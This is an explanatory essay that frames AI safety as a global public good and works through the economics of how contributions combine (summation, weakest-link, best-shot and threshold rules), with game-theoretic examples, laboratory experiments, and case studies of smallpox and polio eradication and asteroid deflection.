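# AI Safety as a Global Public Good: How Contributions Combine and Why It Matters

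## What is a public good, and how do contributions to one combine?

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Street lighting and national defence are standard examples. When the benefits reach people in all or nearly all countries, economists call it a global public good. Researchers and international meetings have begun to apply this term to AI safety, meaning the research, engineering and rules that aim to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The reasoning is that safer AI would benefit everyone, including those who contributed nothing. According to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, the label would imply that the knowledge and practices that make AI safe are open to everyone, regardless of who contributed or where they live.

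A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The economics comes first because it is much older than the worry about AI and mostly unrelated to computers.

### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists today usually reserve the term "public good" for things that are both non-rival and non-excludable. Paul Samuelson introduced the first property in 1954, when he described a "collective consumption good" as one that each person can enjoy without subtracting from anybody else's enjoyment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates this with rice and music. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it too, but they can both listen to Bruckner's Ninth Symphony. Richard Musgrave added the second property, non-excludability,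 in 1959. For example, Bob may pay for the streetlight outside his house, but he cannot keep his neighbour from walking home by it.

The two properties are independent of each other, which gives four kinds of good. Blomquist and colleagues offer international examples of each.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Common-pool good: fish stocks in the ocean |
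| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Which cell of the table a good belongs in depends partly on technology and law, so it can change. Radio was a public good while broadcasters had no easy way to keep people from tuning in, but digital technology has since given them one. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police go after thieves. Some goods also belong partly in two cells. Mancur Olson's example was a parade, which is free to watch from a window above the route but costs money to watch from a seat in the stands. Such a good is called an impure public good, as is one that gives its provider private benefits alongside the public ones.

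Let X be the total quantity of a good and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the quantities available to each of n people. As Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public* explains, the individual quantities of a purely private good add up to the total, so x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X. With a purely public good, each person has the whole quantity, so x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. Nobody can choose a different amount; citizens who would like more or less national defence all live with the level their country has.

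A public good is worth producing if the total amount its users would pay exceeds its cost, because the same unit serves all of them. For a loaf of bread, a single buyer has to be willing to cover the cost. A radio station that costs 150 is worth building for two listeners who value it at 100 each, even though neither would build it alone. They may still not build it, since each may hope to free ride, which means enjoying the station while the other pays for it.

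*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) describes a "privileged group", in which some member gains so much from the good, and has such resources, that it will supply the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes be in this position.

### What makes a public good global

Public goods differ in how widely their benefits spread. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan does not help people in the Bronx, while national defence covers a whole country. Efforts to limit climate change benefit people everywhere, as would eradicating a disease or keeping the risk of world war low. A public good is global if its benefits spread this widely, regardless of how many countries pay for it, so a single state could in principle supply one on its own.

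John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that governments should build lighthouses and pay for them with a compulsory levy, because no private builder could collect a toll from every passing ship. This remedy is unavailable at the global level because no government can tax the whole world. Contributions to a global public good are therefore largely voluntary, or rest on agreements that states choose to join, so it matters a good deal how each contribution affects the amount everyone receives.

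### Hirshleifer's island

Non-rivalry describes how people use a good once it exists, not how the separate efforts of many contributors combine into one shared amount. For a long time economists mostly assumed that these efforts add up, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer considered cases where they do not.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Jack Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each islander can build a dyke along his own stretch of coast in case the sea rises. Once the water tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dyke. An islander who builds higher than that wastes the extra height.

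Hirshleifer called this kind of rule a "social composition function". Many later writers call it an "aggregation technology", and Caparrós and Finus treat the two terms as equivalent in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*. "Technology" here means the rule by which individual contributions combine into the amount of the good that everyone enjoys.

A city under siege gives a compact picture of the main possibilities, which comes from Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Perhaps the city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the builders' work together. Perhaps the wall varies in height and the attackers will come over at the lowest point. Or the city may have several walls, one behind another, of which only the highest matters. Write gᵢ for the contribution of the i-th of n contributors and G for the amount that everyone enjoys. The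 rules are then:

- **Summation:** G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- **Weakest-link:** G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- **Best-shot:** G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- **Threshold:** G = 1 if g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ T, and G = 0 otherwise

The threshold rule fits the radio station, where T is the cost of building it. If contributions total less than T, the station isn't built, and contributions beyond T don't produce a second one. T can also be a number of participants, as with a treaty that takes effect only after a certain number of countries ratify it.

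Caparrós and Finus classify climate change under summation, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Acid rain is a variant in which contributions have different weights, because the wind carries one country's emissions towards its neighbours and another's out to sea. Caparrós and Finus count air-traffic control and minimum standards in marine law as weakest-link goods. A breakthrough in the safe storage of highly radioactive material would be a best-shot good, because once one country has a method that works, a worse method elsewhere adds nothing.

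Their most instructive case is biodiversity, which falls under two rules. If a species needs habitat in several countries at once, its survival depends on the country that protects it least. If one surviving population anywhere is enough, its survival depends on the country that protects it best. The goal is to keep a species alive in both cases, but what the species needs determines which rule applies.

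Brooks thinks Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link rule, because an islander can build a dyke around his entire plot, including the inland side, and then his neighbour's low wall no longer affects him. Brooks works this out for a square island that two people split down the middle, so that each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. An islander who wants his own protection builds three sides' worth of dyke, his coast plus the inner border. His neighbour, now protected on the inland side, needs only two. Together they build five sides, where a shared ring would take four. Separate protection therefore wastes some effort, but it lets the two have different levels of safety. A good follows the weakest-link rule only if contributors cannot protect themselves separately, and anyone who classifies a good as weakest-link has to show that they cannot.

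### One formula for three of the rules

Summation, weakest-link and best-shot look like three unrelated pieces of arithmetic. In fact they are points on one scale. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, work with a general formula that gives each contributor a weight. If every contributor has the same weight, 1/n, it becomes

G = [(1/n) Σ gᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Σ means "add up over all contributors" and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number that sets how much the small contributions count against the large ones. In words: raise each contribution to the power ρ, take the average, then undo the power.

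When ρ = 1, the exponents have no effect, so G is the average contribution. This is the total divided by n, so G is proportional to the total when the number of contributors is fixed.

As ρ falls without limit, G approaches the minimum. To see why, call the smallest contribution m and take it outside the bracket:

G = m × [(1/n) Σ (gᵢ/m)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Every ratio gᵢ/m is at least 1. At ρ = −20, a contribution twice the size of the smallest enters the sum as 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, so in practice only the smallest contributions affect the sum. The average in the bracket lies between 1/n and 1. Raising it to the power 1/ρ, which is now close to zero, gives a result close to 1, so G is close to m. If we instead factor out the largest contribution and let ρ rise without limit, the same steps show that G approaches that largest contribution.

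Most real goods probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and the formula has room for them. For values of ρ below 1 the good is of the weaker-link type: small contributions count most, but not alone. Above 1 it is of the better-shot type, in which large contributions count most, but again not alone. Cornes and Hartley's algebra makes this precise. With equal weights, a small addition to contributor i's effort raises G at the rate

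(1/n) × (gᵢ/G)^(ρ−1)

When ρ = 1, the exponent is zero and everyone's addition has the same effect, 1/n. When ρ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so an addition has the greatest effect if it comes from whoever contributes least. When ρ is above 1, the effect is greatest for whoever contributes most.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but G approaches the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of the n contributions) as ρ approaches 0 from either side. When ρ is negative, even for a mild weaker-link good, G is zero if any one contributor gives nothing, however much the others give.

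Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, filled in the middle ground another way, by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each rank a weight. If all the weights are 1, the result is the total. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the result is the minimum. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest give cases in between. This version is easier to compute than the Cornes and Hartley formula, but a contribution's weight depends only on its rank, while in their formula the size of the gaps between contributions matters too.

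The family does not include the threshold rule. At a threshold, a slightly larger contribution raises the good from nothing to its full amount, and no value of ρ produces that jump.

### Five countries

Suppose five countries contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units to a global public good. The table shows how much of the good results under each rule, and the gain if either the smallest or the largest contributor adds one unit. The threshold in this example is a total of 21 units.

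| Rule | Amount of the good | Gain if the country giving 1 adds a unit | Gain if the country giving 10 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (ρ = 1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker-link (ρ = −1) | 2.29 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Better-shot (ρ = 2) | 5.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Best-shot | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold (total of 21) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under summation, it makes no difference who adds the next unit. Under the weakest-link rule, only the country that gives the least can increase the good by itself. Its next unit takes the good from 1 to 2, but the unit after that adds nothing unless the country that gives 2 also gives more. Under the best-shot rule, only the leader's next unit increases the good. The country that gives 4 could raise its contribution to 9 and the amount of the good would stay the same.

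Intermediate values of ρ weaken this pattern but don't reverse it. At ρ = −1, each of the middle three countries can raise the amount of the good a little (by 0.19, 0.09 and 0.05, from the smallest contributor of the three to the largest). As ρ moves further from zero, the amount slowly approaches its limits. It is 1.37 at ρ = −5 and 1.08 at ρ = −20, against a limit of 1, and 7.27 at ρ = 5 and 9.23 at ρ = 20, against a limit of 10.

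The result in the threshold row depends on where the threshold lies. If the threshold is 21, the group is one unit short, and any country can complete the good by adding that unit. If it is 30, one more unit from any country would not be enough. If it is 15, the good already exists with five units to spare, so the countries that give 1 and 4 could both withdraw without the group losing it.

The distribution of contributions also matters. If one unit moved from the country that gives 10 to the country that gives 1, the total would still be 20, but the weakest-link amount would rise from 1 to 2 and the best-shot amount would fall from 10 to 9. If all five countries gave 4 each, the formula would yield 4 at every value of ρ. If one country gave all 20 units, the best-shot amount would be 20 and the weakest-link amount would be zero.

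## How does the way contributions combine change the incentive to contribute?

In the five-country example, the rule for combining contributions determined whose next unit would raise the amount of the good. Whether that country would want to pay for the unit depends on what the unit costs, how much the country would benefit from it, and what the country expects the others to do.

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each decide whether to contribute to a public good, and contributing costs a country 6. The benefit depends on the rule:

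- **Summation:** each contribution gives every country 4.
- **Weakest-link:** each country gets 12 if all three contribute, and otherwise nothing.
- **Best-shot:** each country gets 12 if at least one contributes.
- **Threshold:** each country gets 12 if at least two contribute.

If all three countries contribute, each ends up with 12 − 6 = 6 under every rule. The table shows one country's result in every case. The first number is its result if it contributes, and the second is its result if it doesn't.

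| Rule | Neither of the others contributes | One of the others contributes | Both of the others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | −2 or 0 | 2 or 4 | 6 or 8 |
| Weakest-link | −6 or 0 | −6 or 0 | 6 or 0 |
| Best-shot | 6 or 0 | 6 or 12 | 6 or 12 |
| Threshold | −6 or 0 | 6 or 0 | 6 or 12 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no country would do better by changing only its own choice. The table is enough to find the equilibria for each rule.

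### Four rules, four problems

Under summation, a country that contributes gives up 6 and gets back only 4 of the 12 its contribution produces in total, so contributing leaves it 2 worse off in every column. The only equilibrium is that nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, although each country would get 6 if all three contributed. This is the standard free-riding problem, which game theorists call the prisoners' dilemma.

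Under the weakest-link rule, there are two equilibria, one in which all three countries contribute and one in which none does. If only one or two contribute, they get nothing in return and would rather stop. No country can free ride, because if it holds back while the other two contribute, it loses the good too. Each country lacks assurance that the others will contribute. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described much the same situation in 1755, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep at it, but each could leave to catch a rabbit alone.

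Under the best-shot rule, exactly one country contributes in equilibrium. That country ends up with 6 and the other two with 12 each. There are three such equilibria, one for each possible contributor. All three countries want somebody to contribute, but each would prefer it to be one of the others, so the problem is determining which one will volunteer.

The threshold rule has one equilibrium in which no country contributes and three equilibria in which exactly two countries do. A lone contributor wastes its money, and so does a third contributor. The countries therefore need assurance that enough others will contribute, as under the weakest-link rule, and they also have to settle which two will pay.

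Except under summation, a contribution is worth 12 to the country that makes it if it is decisive, and nothing otherwise. Since contributing costs 6, a country expects to gain from it only if the chance of being decisive is more than one half. Suppose a country thinks that each of the others will independently contribute with probability p. Under the weakest-link rule, its contribution is decisive if both others contribute, which has probability p², so p must be above 71%. With ten countries instead of three, p must be above 93%.

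Under the best-shot rule, a contribution is decisive if nobody else makes one. If the countries can't agree on a volunteer, another equilibrium is for each to contribute at random with a probability of 29%. Nobody then contributes in 35% of cases, and two or three countries contribute in 21%, although one would have been enough. Under the threshold rule, a contribution is decisive if exactly one of the other two countries contributes. If each of them contributes with probability p, the chance of that is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A country that thinks the other two are equally likely to contribute can therefore at best break even by contributing, so it can expect to gain only if it thinks one is more likely to contribute than the other.

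The outcome can also change if the countries decide one after another and can see what the earlier ones did. Under the weakest-link rule, C will contribute if A and B already have, so B can safely follow A, and A can safely begin. This rules out the outcome in which nobody contributes. Under the best-shot rule, A and B hold back and leave C to contribute. Under the threshold rule, A holds back and the other two contribute. Under summation, the order makes no difference because contributing loses money whatever the others have done.

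### When countries differ

Now suppose that C is poor. A weakest-link good is still worth 12 each to A and B, but only 4 to C, which has more urgent uses for its money. Contributing costs 6, so C would lose 2 even if A and B had already contributed. Without C's contribution the good isn't provided, even though it would bring 28 in total benefits for 18 in total costs.

A and B might send C the 6 it needs. If the money comes without conditions, C will keep it for something better, because doing its part is worth only 4 to it. A and B do better to help in kind, for instance by sending equipment and staff to carry out C's part. If they spend 3 each on this, each pays 9 in all and gets 12. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) mentions two weakest-link goods that the economists Vicary, Sandler and Barrett have studied: protection against aircraft hijacking and the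 control of contagious disease. In both, a gap in one country's defences exposes the others.

Cash sometimes works. If C valued the good at 12 but had only 2 to spend, a grant of 4 would be enough, because C would want to spend it on the good. In the original example, the donors could instead pay C after it contributes. Any payment above 2 would make contributing worthwhile for C, whereas help in kind costs the donors the full 6. But someone would have to check that C had contributed. The donors also have an incentive to free-ride, since A and B would each prefer the other to pay for C. A would gain nothing by paying C's whole share, because it would then spend 12 in total on a good it values at 12.

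Under the best-shot rule, unequal stakes can make the good easier to provide by settling which country pays. Suppose the good is worth 30 to A and 5 each to B and C. B and C wouldn't pay 6 for it even if nobody else did, so A gains nothing by waiting for them. A contributes alone and gains 24. The three countries are a privileged group in Olson's sense, because one of them gains enough to pay alone. In the original best-shot game every country gains enough to pay alone, so that group is privileged too, but it can still get stuck while each country waits for another to go first.

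A privileged group may still get less of the good than would be best for it. Suppose a better version would cost A another 10 and be worth 8 more to A and 3 more to each of the other two members. The total gain of 14 exceeds the cost, but A would get only 8 of it, so A stays with the basic version.

A large stake can also solve the problem under summation. If each contribution cost 6 and were worth 7 to A, A would contribute whatever B and C did. Under the weakest-link rule, A's own contribution achieves nothing without the others, however much A values the good. But if the good is worth 30 to A, A could pay 18 for all three contributions and still gain 12. A country with a large stake in a weakest-link good therefore has good reason to pay for other countries' shares.

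### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

Economists have tested many of these predictions by having volunteers play such games for real money. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) was an early comparison of the rules. It predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. When players moved one after another, the results strongly confirmed the theory for weakest-link, best-shot and summation. When players chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. That fits the three-country game, where seeing an earlier contribution removes the need to guess. But these experiments used two-player games, and two players are the easiest group to coordinate.

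*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments with students at Texas A&M University in which larger groups did much worse than smaller ones. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In each round, students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

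A student deciding between 7 and 1 faces the same threshold as in the three-country game: 7 is the better choice if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the student only has to be more than 50% sure that the other will choose 7, but in a group of 15, the student would have to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

Effort varied widely in the first round but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, so that choosing 7, the highest level, carried no risk. In those groups, 84% chose it immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing the lowest level within five rounds. The students clearly understood which choices earned the most, but having succeeded together didn't keep them choosing high effort once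 the risk returned.

The same students also played in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they had a new partner each round, their efforts showed no clear trend, so a small group was not enough by itself to produce high effort.

In a related set of experiments, earnings depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one low choice could no longer pull down everyone's earnings. Each group settled at the median it had in the first round. The payoffs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the median instead of the minimum, but it suggests that the collapse had a lot to do with the power of a single low contributor.

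Binding promises would remove the risk of contributing to a good that somebody else lets fail. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) proposes that each player in a weakest-link game commit to match the lowest investment among the others. For summation games, it proposes matching the others' average, rounded down. In the three-country game, both commitments amount to "I contribute if the other two do". If all three countries are bound this way under summation, one that withdraws causes the others to withdraw too and gets 0 instead of 6, so it no longer gains by free riding. The paper envisages making these commitments through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a deposit and pay it out automatically. This works for money, but a government's future inspections or vaccinations are harder to put on deposit.

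### Thresholds, known and unknown

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a threshold game in which players try to avoid a loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the game, describes the original set-up. Six players had €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, half of all the money in the game, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

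A player who gives an equal share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody in the group gives anything, a player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target with equal shares therefore leaves players better off only at 90% risk. Although the players knew exactly how much their group needed, only about half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk, and most groups failed at the lower risks.

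In theory, uncertainty about the threshold weakens the incentive to contribute. Suppose that in the three-country game the number of contributions needed could be one, two or three, each equally likely. Every contribution then raises the chance of success by one third. Since success is worth 12 to each country, a contribution is worth 4 to each and costs the contributor 6. These are the same payoffs as in the summation game at the start of the section, so nobody contributes. A country has a chance to be decisive when the threshold is known, but under uncertainty its contribution only improves the odds a little, and much of the benefit goes to others.

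Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail and tested the result on 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1.00 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was exactly 150 in one version. In the others, a computerised wheel picked it from a range averaging 150 after the players had chosen how many chips to buy. A group could buy only 100 of the cheaper chips, so reaching 150 required some of the expensive ones.

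If the range is W chips wide, one more chip within it raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back, so buying it is worthwhile only if W is no more than about 15.8 (15/0.95). For the group, the same chip is worth €150/W and costs a net €0.50, so even in the widest range the players would do best together by buying all their chips.

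| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip's effect on the risk | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; 1 lowered its risk by 7% | 18% |

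Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. The players could announce their intentions before they chose, so a lack of communication doesn't explain the failures. Promises also became less reliable as the range widened. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that uncertainty about where the threshold lay undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

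A later experiment only partly supports this. Carlsson and colleagues had groups of ten students in Vienna play a similar game, with a threshold either for each member (weakest-link) or for the group's total (summation). Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to give 15 of their 20 tokens, or an unknown number between 10 and 20. Under summation, the group had to give 150 tokens in total, or an unknown number between 100 and 200. When the threshold was known, 90% of groups succeeded under the weakest-link rule and 60% under summation. When it was unknown, the average chance of success fell to 15% under the weakest-link rule and 50% under summation, though the drop under summation was not statistically significant.

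Average contributions hardly changed under either rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the damage came from the 5% of players who gave nothing when the threshold was uncertain. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one such player, and under this rule the others can't make up for it.

The summation results partly contradict Barrett and Dannenberg. Carlsson and colleagues also tested a range of 140 to 160, where groups had an average 74% chance of success, while every group in the earlier experiment failed. But an expensive token cost €0.50 in Vienna instead of €1.00. At that price, the formula puts the dividing line at about 33, so a range of 20 is narrow enough for cooperation to hold. The range of 100 to 200 is much too wide at either price, so the two experiments do disagree there. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their players kept their promises more often,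 or that the earlier players had already learned from five practice rounds how others behave, but they can't say which explanation is right.

The effect of uncertainty may also depend on how high the threshold is. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds. When the average threshold required half of the players' tokens, uncertainty did not significantly change how much they gave. When it required three quarters, they gave less under uncertainty. So uncertainty reduces cooperation in many of these experiments, but how much depends on the price of contributing and how high the threshold is.

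Communication helped groups reach the threshold under both rules. In Vienna, the same players first chose without communicating, and only 30% of groups would have reached a known threshold under either rule. After everyone had announced a pledge, the shares rose to the 90% and 60% reported above. Players could break their pledges without penalty, but they have little reason to do so when they mainly need assurance that others will contribute.

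### From students to states

Experimenters can change the rule, the group size or what the players know about the threshold while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with historical events. The collapse of effort in Texas is therefore good evidence that people can fail to supply a good that they all want and that nobody can free ride on, but we can't conclude from it that 72% of governments would choose the lowest effort. The players were students with a few dollars at stake, and in most of these games they had identical payoffs and knew them exactly. Governments have unequal stakes, often disagree about the benefits and may not even know what range a threshold lies in.

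Some researchers have made the games a little more like international politics. *Resource heterogeneity* reports an unjust distribution of effort when the six players in Milinski's game received between €20 and €60 each instead of equal sums. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which uses the same kind of game, reports that poor players contributed disproportionately. These results matter for any scheme that relies on the rich to make up a shortfall voluntarily.

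A state also negotiates through people who answer to others at home. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which 630 students played versions of the collective-risk game. In one version, groups chose representatives to play for them. These representatives enforced cooperation through extortion, pushing others to give more while giving less themselves. Players can therefore meet a target at the expense of those who give way.

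Finally, states, unlike the students, deal with each other for decades and on many subjects, so they can reward or punish one another outside the game. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that states need such rewards and punishments when a threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to make them cooperate. Their example is the threat of trade restrictions, which can make staying out of an agreement costly even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

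## What do disease control and asteroid defence show?

Governments have tried to supply both weakest-link and best-shot goods. These attempts are messier evidence than an experiment, but they involve real states with unequal stakes. Smallpox is the best-documented weakest-link case.

### Smallpox and the last infected country

The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), estimates that 10 to 15 million people caught the disease that year and 1.5 to 2 million died. Rich countries had been free of it since the 1950s, but they kept vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. In 1968 this cost the United States about $150 million.

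Each rich country was in effect maintaining its own dyke, like the islanders in Brooks's version of Anarchia. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) distinguishes controlling a disease from eradicating it. Any country can control a disease within its borders, and when it does, its neighbours face less risk and have less reason to make an effort themselves, which leaves room for free riding. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because it means ending transmission everywhere and so depends on the place where that is hardest. Once it succeeds, every country can stop vaccinating.

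By late 1975 Ethiopia was the only country where smallpox still circulated continually. The country had few roads or health services, and civil strife was widespread. The local form of the virus was mild, and as *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out, famine was a much bigger problem. Ethiopia was therefore in much the same position as the poor country C in the three-country game. The campaign sent in helicopters, recruited local volunteers and contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976. But war and the flight of refugees carried the disease back into Somalia, where the last naturally occurring case appeared on 26 October 1977.

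Until then, no other country could safely give up vaccination, however well it had dealt with smallpox at home. Even afterwards, governments needed assurance that the disease was gone, because they knew that some of them had hidden cases. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists to 63 countries, at least two years after the last known case in each area, to check that local health services would have noticed any remaining smallpox.

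Barrett asks whether the last infected country would gain from eliminating a disease once all the others have. If so, countries mainly need assurance that the others will eliminate it too. Otherwise, somebody has to compel or pay the last country, and WHO has no power to compel it. Smallpox mostly fit the first, easier case. By Barrett's figures, India stood to gain about as much as the United States, at an extra cost of only about $17 million. India needed help more than persuasion, since it had already tried to eliminate the disease by itself and failed for lack of technical and managerial expertise.

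### Who paid for smallpox eradication

The campaign cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. The infected countries spent roughly $200 million, though Fenner and colleagues had good financial data from only a few of them. The other $98 million came from international sources. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the same history, the largest national donors were the United States with $25.0 million, Sweden with $15.7 million and the Soviet Union with $8.8 million. The Soviet figure is probably too low because the Soviet Union gave mostly vaccine, which donors valued on average at $17 per thousand doses, about half of what it cost to make in industrialised countries. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979.

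Much of the help came in kind, which is the best way to help a country like C in the three-country game. In western and central Africa, governments paid their own staff, the United States provided vaccine and nearly everything else, and WHO covered petrol and vehicle repairs. These small sums allowed the governments to take part. Some poorer countries also became suppliers. By late 1968, for example, Kenya was making enough vaccine for several of its neighbours.

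Vaccinating one person cost about $6.50 in the United States and $0.10 in developing countries, so rich countries could buy far more protection per dollar abroad than at home. Barrett estimates that the benefits of eradication were about 450 times the international spending on it. He excludes other spending on the grounds that infected countries would have spent something on control anyway. Counting the full $298 million, the ratio is still about 150 to 1. The United States alone gained about $5 billion, or 50 times the total international spending.

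The United States would therefore have gained by covering that bill even if nobody else had given anything. Yet the campaign was always short of money. In 1966 WHO's member states approved the campaign's first annual budget of $2.4 million by a very narrow margin. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to be infected, the head of the campaign, Donald Henderson, warned that he couldn't fund the work there beyond April or May. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that eradication "very nearly failed", although in theory free riding should not have threatened either the elimination of the disease or the financing.

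Barrett's earlier paper suggests two reasons. The first is that the United States may have held back in the hope that others would pay, as in the best-shot game, or because it thought that countries that shared the benefits should share the costs. The second is that although eradication would save each country a lot, the savings were spread so thinly among its citizens that no group lobbied for them. Elimination and its funding were different goods, because every infected country had to eliminate the disease but the money could come from anyone.

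### Polio and the limits of money

The campaign against polio began in 1988 and, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication* (2017), was meant to take 12 years. It has removed the wild virus from all but two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 6 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2021, but 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. In 2021 and 2022, the virus caused 9 cases in countries where it was not endemic.

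Polio cases have recently risen in Afghanistan and fallen in Pakistan, the two remaining countries. ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by 25 October 2026, twice as many as in the whole of 2025. Pakistan had 74 cases in 2024 and 31 in 2025, and *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026) gives 11 for 2026 by the start of December.

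The Taliban have barred house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan since autumn 2024. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) says that teams now vaccinate at mosques and other fixed sites, and WHO considers this an obstacle to reaching every child in the areas at highest risk. The ban probably explains part of the increase, but not all of the difficulty. Afghan cases fell slightly in 2025, the first full year of the ban, and Pakistan had its 74 cases without a ban. In November 2026 the Taliban announced a national campaign to vaccinate 12.8 million children under five.

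Funding gaps also threaten polio eradication, according to *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026). But Afghanistan shows a limit to paying for the weakest link. In the three-country game, A and B could carry out C's part themselves. In practice they need C's permission, and no amount of donor money can get vaccinators to every home if the government won't allow house-to-house visits.

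Polio is also harder to detect than smallpox. Smallpox caused an unmistakable rash, and people infected without symptoms did not pass it on. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms but can still spread it, so a country may be the weakest link for months without knowing it. The difference between the two campaigns therefore comes partly from biology, not only from politics or incentives.

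### Deflecting an asteroid

If a very large asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful deflection would save everyone, which makes deflection a standard example of a best-shot good. NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit. The collision shortened that time by about 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes.

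DART cost the United States about $325 million. For 2025, NASA requested well over $200 million for planetary defence, mostly for a space telescope to find dangerous asteroids. The European Space Agency has spent about €360 million on Hera, a spacecraft launched in 2024 to examine what DART did to Dimorphos. China is planning a deflection test of its own.

American leadership in asteroid defence is only weak evidence that the best-shot rule applies, because a rich country with a lot to lose will often pay the most under any rule. The United States was also the largest national donor of money to smallpox eradication, where the weakest-link rule applied. It has the world's largest space budget for reasons that have little to do with asteroids.

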